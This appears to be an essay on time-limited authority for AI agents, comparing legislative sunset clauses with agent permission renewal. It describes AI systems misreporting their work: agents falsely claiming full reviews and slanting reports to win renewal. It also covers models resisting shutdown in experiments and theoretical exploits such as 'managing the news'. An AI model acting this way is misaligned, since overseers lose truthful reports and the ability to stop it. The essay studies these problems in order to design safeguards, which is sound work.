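If the permanent version had a 30% chance of passing and would last 40 years, its expected time in force would be 12 years. A two-year version with a 90% chance of passing and a 90% chance at each renewal would have an expected time in force of 18 years, so the sunset clause would have made things worse. The clause would help only if legislators refused more than 15% of renewals.

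Defenders reply that in a crisis the permanent version would pass too. If its chance of passing were also 90%, it would average 36 years, twice as long as the temporary one. This seems the more realistic comparison for the Coronavirus Act, which hardly anyone in Parliament opposed. Defenders can also point to cases where legislatures refused to renew powers. Canada gave its police powers of preventive arrest in 2001 with a five-year limit, and in 2007 its House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. The powers lapsed, but Canada's Parliament restored them in 2013.

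The critics' argument applies to agents as well. A short term is a poor reason to give an agent broader permissions, because an owner who would never give it lasting permission to delete databases may give it for two days, and then renew it every two days without much thought.

### What carries over to agents

Emergencies that presidents renew last far longer than most people would expect of a one-year power. Presidents are accountable to voters and change every four or eight years, and new presidents have sometimes ended their predecessors' emergencies. A controlling agent that renews its own subagents has none of these checks. A human renewer may also struggle to judge impartially if their project depends on the agent. A company could let that person request a renewal but have somebody else decide, as Microsoft's approval rounds allow.

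The surveillance laws show that the person who renews a power may have incomplete information. A permission service's list of what an agent did can be accurate and still omit the dangerous part, if it counts only what somebody has defined as an action. Suppose the migration agent has one logged permission to query customer records, but can also read them through a search tool that the service doesn't log. The service's summary might then show no unauthorized queries. Somebody other than the agent's operators should occasionally check what the list leaves out.

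The harm a lapse would cause also affects whether people feel able to refuse renewal. Members of Congress could hold out for reforms in June 2026 partly because they expected surveillance to continue. An owner who knows that refusing will strand half the company's customers between two systems will probably renew regardless of what the summary contains. Giving the agent narrow permission to finish or undo open work would make it easier to refuse. But a grace period as generous as Congress's would let the migration agent keep all its powers for nine months after the lapse, and nobody would have much reason to decide anything until the end of that period.

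Other parts of the legislatures' experience don't transfer. A legislature has an opposition that looks for reasons to refuse, argues in public and can trade its votes for changes to the law. The migration has one owner, who set up the project and wants it to succeed. A company could ask a second person to write the case against each major renewal, but that person would know less than an opposition party usually does and would have less to gain if the renewal were refused.

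Silence from a legislature also means something different from silence from an agent's principal. Members of Congress had been arguing about section 702 for months when it lapsed, whereas the migration's owner may have said nothing because they were in hospital. Legislative history is therefore useful evidence about whether renewal catches authority that people no longer need or have started to misuse. It offers almost no evidence about cases where the principal disappears and the authority lapses without anyone having to refuse renewal.

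## What an agent gains from being renewed

An agent can gain from renewal even if it doesn't fear being stopped. For example, if its goal is to finish a migration and its grant lapses on day four, before the work is done, it can't reach that goal. The people who decide whether to renew the grant often learn how the work is going from the agent itself, and a report that persuades them to renew helps the agent reach its goal.

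Suppose the migration's owner reads a report from the agent at the end of each two-day term. If the agent honestly reports that some records failed to copy, the owner renews with probability 0.6. A flattering report that omits the failures raises that probability to 0.9. If another term is worth V to the agent, flattery gains it 0.9V − 0.6V, or 0.3V, in expected value. The migration needs five renewals, so the agent has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of reaching day eleven if it always reports honestly and about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) if it always flatters.

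### Silence and approval

An agent whose grant lasts until revoked has the same incentive to flatter. Suppose an owner who reads the honest report revokes the grant with probability 0.4, and one who reads the flattering report does so with probability 0.1. The slant is again worth 0.3V. The two arrangements differ when the owner may not respond at all. If p is the chance that the owner reads the report and acts on it, the agent's chance of continuing is:

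| Report | Grant lasts until revoked | Grant lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 − 0.4p | 0.6p |
| Flattering | 1 − 0.1p | 0.9p |
| Gain from the slant | 0.3p | 0.3p |

An agent whose authority lasts until revoked keeps it if the owner does nothing, so the agent benefits from being overlooked. Requiring renewal removes that benefit, because the agent then needs the owner's approval. But flattering the owner helps the agent as much as before, and the agent now also benefits if the owner approves requests without reading them, as many people do.

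### The shutdown problem

Most theoretical work on these incentives concerns agents that run until somebody stops them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted it to stop when someone pressed the button, to have no reason to prevent or cause a press, to make sure its subagents would stop too, and otherwise to do its job. This is hard to arrange with rewards, because the agent gains by preventing a press if stopping scores too low and by causing one if stopping scores too high.

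*Utility indifference*, an idea from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), tries to balance the two. Let U_N score the agent's normal work and U_S score how well it shuts down. The agent's total score is U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f if somebody does, where

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

E[ ] is the score the agent expects, given its first action. The correction f makes the expected score the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent won't give up any score to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent then behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press the button.

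Their proofs don't depend on which outcome is the default, so "press" can also mean "nobody renewed the grant". An indifferent migration agent would gain nothing by flattering the owner. But it would act as if renewal were certain, so it might start a twenty-minute switch of customers with ten minutes left. It also wouldn't accept even a tiny delay in its work to ensure that its subagents stopped when the grant lapsed. This second fault does less harm if services check every grant themselves, because they would refuse the subagents' requests.

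Lapsing authority makes a third fault worse. In one of Soares and colleagues' examples, an indifferent agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so with the correction the agent scores 10 either way. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that had to request its own renewals wouldn't need the arm, since it could choose not to ask after a bad result. It could then take wild risks with the migration, because failures wouldn't lower its score.

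### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled an agent that aims to serve a human but isn't sure what the human wants. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off. Waiting is much like asking for renewal. They proved that if the human allows only actions that help, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is better whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or harm.

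Suppose the agent thinks its next step has a 95% chance of being worth $100 to the owner and a 5% chance of costing $200. Acting at once is worth $85 on average. Waiting is worth $95, because the owner would stop the harmful step.

The human in this game always answers. Suppose instead that the owner answers with probability p:

- If silence lets the step go ahead, waiting is worth 95p + 85(1 − p), which is never less than $85.
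- If silence stops the step, waiting is worth 95p, which is more than $85 only if p is above about 89%.

The result therefore carries over to lapsing authority only when the owner reliably answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why by comparing a human's decision to switch the agent off with a lightning strike. The human's decision is evidence that the agent's action was bad, but the lightning strike isn't. If stops happen at random, the agent does at least as well by choosing for itself. A lapse caused by the owner being on a flight is closer to the lightning strike. This is another reason for services to enforce the lapse, and for a deputy to answer when the owner can't.

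*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an agent and an owner who may each know things the other doesn't. For example, only the owner may have heard about a lawsuit. In this model, giving either side more information can make the agent wait for the owner's decision more often or less often.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In 2024 he proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a request to stop is a warning that continuing may do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes could well comply. This objection is much weaker when authority lapses, because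 an owner's silence may not be a warning.

Under Thornley's proposal, the agent prefers better results among runs of the same length, but chooses at random between different lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), using small grid worlds where the agents collect coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end. Because runs stop by default, these experiments resemble renewal more closely than the other theories do.

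In one of these worlds, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. Its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. So collecting the coin worth 2 in a short run gets the same reward as collecting the coin worth 4 in a long one. The rest of the formula discourages the agent from repeatedly choosing the same length. In it, i is the number of the current run, k is how many lengths are available, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and λ was 0.9. After two long runs, the reward is 0.9 for a third long run and 1.11 for a short one.

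On worlds they hadn't seen before, agents trained with two standard methods scored about 0.75 out of 1 for collecting coins and for choosing lengths evenly. A language model given multiple-choice versions scored 1.0 and 0.96. In another version of the abstract, Cullen and colleagues describe a harder test, in which models could give something up to influence when they stopped. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. The method works in toy settings, but in the harder test it reduced this behavior without eliminating it.

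Thorstad's other objection is that such agents waste opportunities. An agent that presses the button half the time would still do so if the longer run were worth 400 instead of 4. If the migration agent had to press a button for each of its five renewals, and did so half the time, it would finish only one time in 32. But the owner is supposed to decide how long the migration agent runs. If something other than the agent sends the renewal request, the agent's lack of preference does the owner very little harm.

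A more extreme proposal, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), would give an agent the goal of being shut down. The main worry is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. Authority that lapses should reduce that risk, since the agent would only have to wait for it to expire.

### How accurately agents describe their work

There is now good evidence that agents' reports are often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, then checked which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it gave a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed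 a full review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

The figure for real work is lower but still substantial. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from the SWE-chat session records with what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). If each of the migration's five renewals depended on one such report, and the errors were independent, the chance that all five reports were sound would be only about 10%. However, a single bad claim was enough for a report to be included in the 37%, and that claim may have concerned something minor. Yang and colleagues also examined a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them. Of the retracted claims they could classify, 69% overstated success.

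Developers have noticed the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) now include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work. They add that METR, an independent evaluator, reports that models overclaim.

None of this shows that agents flatter people in order to continue. Smyth and colleagues' prompts put no pressure on the agents, and no renewal depended on the reports. The agents may have learned in training that work scores well when it looks finished. But whatever the reason for the error, a report that wrongly says the copying went well encourages the owner to renew the agent's authority.

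### Making flattery pay less

The owner could check reports against records the agent doesn't write, such as the old database's own log of reads. Suppose the check catches a slanted report with probability q. If the owner then reads a corrected version, slanting is still worth 0.3V(1 − q) to the agent, because it loses nothing by trying. If the owner instead refuses renewal, a slanted report succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − q), which is worse for the agent than an honest report once q is above one-third. But that rule also punishes innocent mistakes and may stop work the owner wants. It would be simpler to base renewal on the records alone.

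Somebody still has to interpret the records, which may run to thousands of entries, but software can help. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that averages its accuracy on sound and unsound reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when given a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. The detector can't find what the records leave out, which was also a problem with the surveillance audits.

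The permission service, rather than the agent, could send the renewal request. The agent then couldn't control when the request arrived or how it was worded, and couldn't limit what the owner hears by failing to ask. This helps less if the agent can still write to the owner about its progress just before the decision. The request also shouldn't come from a controlling agent whose own work depends on the answer.

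Developers could also remove the reward for renewal from training. Leaving out an explicit bonus for renewal isn't enough, because the extra time would still earn extra reward. If training scored an agent by how many records it copied, a second two-day term would double its score. Dividing the score by the most it could have copied in the time allowed, as Cullen and colleagues do with coins, removes that gain. Market pressure may work against this remedy. A company that keeps whichever version of its agent customers renew most often could end up choosing the one that flatters them, even if training never rewarded renewal.

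### Whether present agents want to continue

Sceptics doubt that today's agents have any stable wish to keep running. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that theorems about what most possible goals would favour are weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad is similarly cautious about the experiments. In one, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three leading models kept solving maths problems in 88% to 95% of trials after a warning that the next step would shut them down. A stable wish to continue should survive a change of wording, but an instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3. Grok 4's rate fell only to 72%. A Google DeepMind team reportedly eliminated the behaviour in three models by making the instructions clearer.

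A larger study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), also found fairly low rates of non-compliance. It inserted requests to stop into recorded work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in three sets of tasks, often citing unfinished work or doubts about the request. In all three sets, they complied most often when the request said that the task had been cancelled. That suggests some attachment to the task rather than to running for its own sake, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Attachment to the task would still make flattery worthwhile until the migration was finished.

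A direct test would give two groups of agents the same half-finished work, with known faults, and ask them to report on it. Researchers would tell one group that the owner will use the report to decide on renewal, and the other that the decision has already been made. Suppose each group had 1,000 runs, and 70% of reports were misleading when renewal depended on them, compared with 55% when it didn't. The 15-point gap would measure the effect of the incentive, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. Repeating the test with finished work would distinguish a wish to complete the task from a wish to keep running, and varying the wording would show whether either wish was stable.

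Agents may behave differently if they recognize a test, so the researchers should use real work where they can. Biyani and colleagues found that tests made from developers' actual conversations were harder to recognize than those made from standard benchmarks. A company would also have to test each model it used, because the rate at which models failed to stop ranged from zero to 11.7% on one set of tasks.
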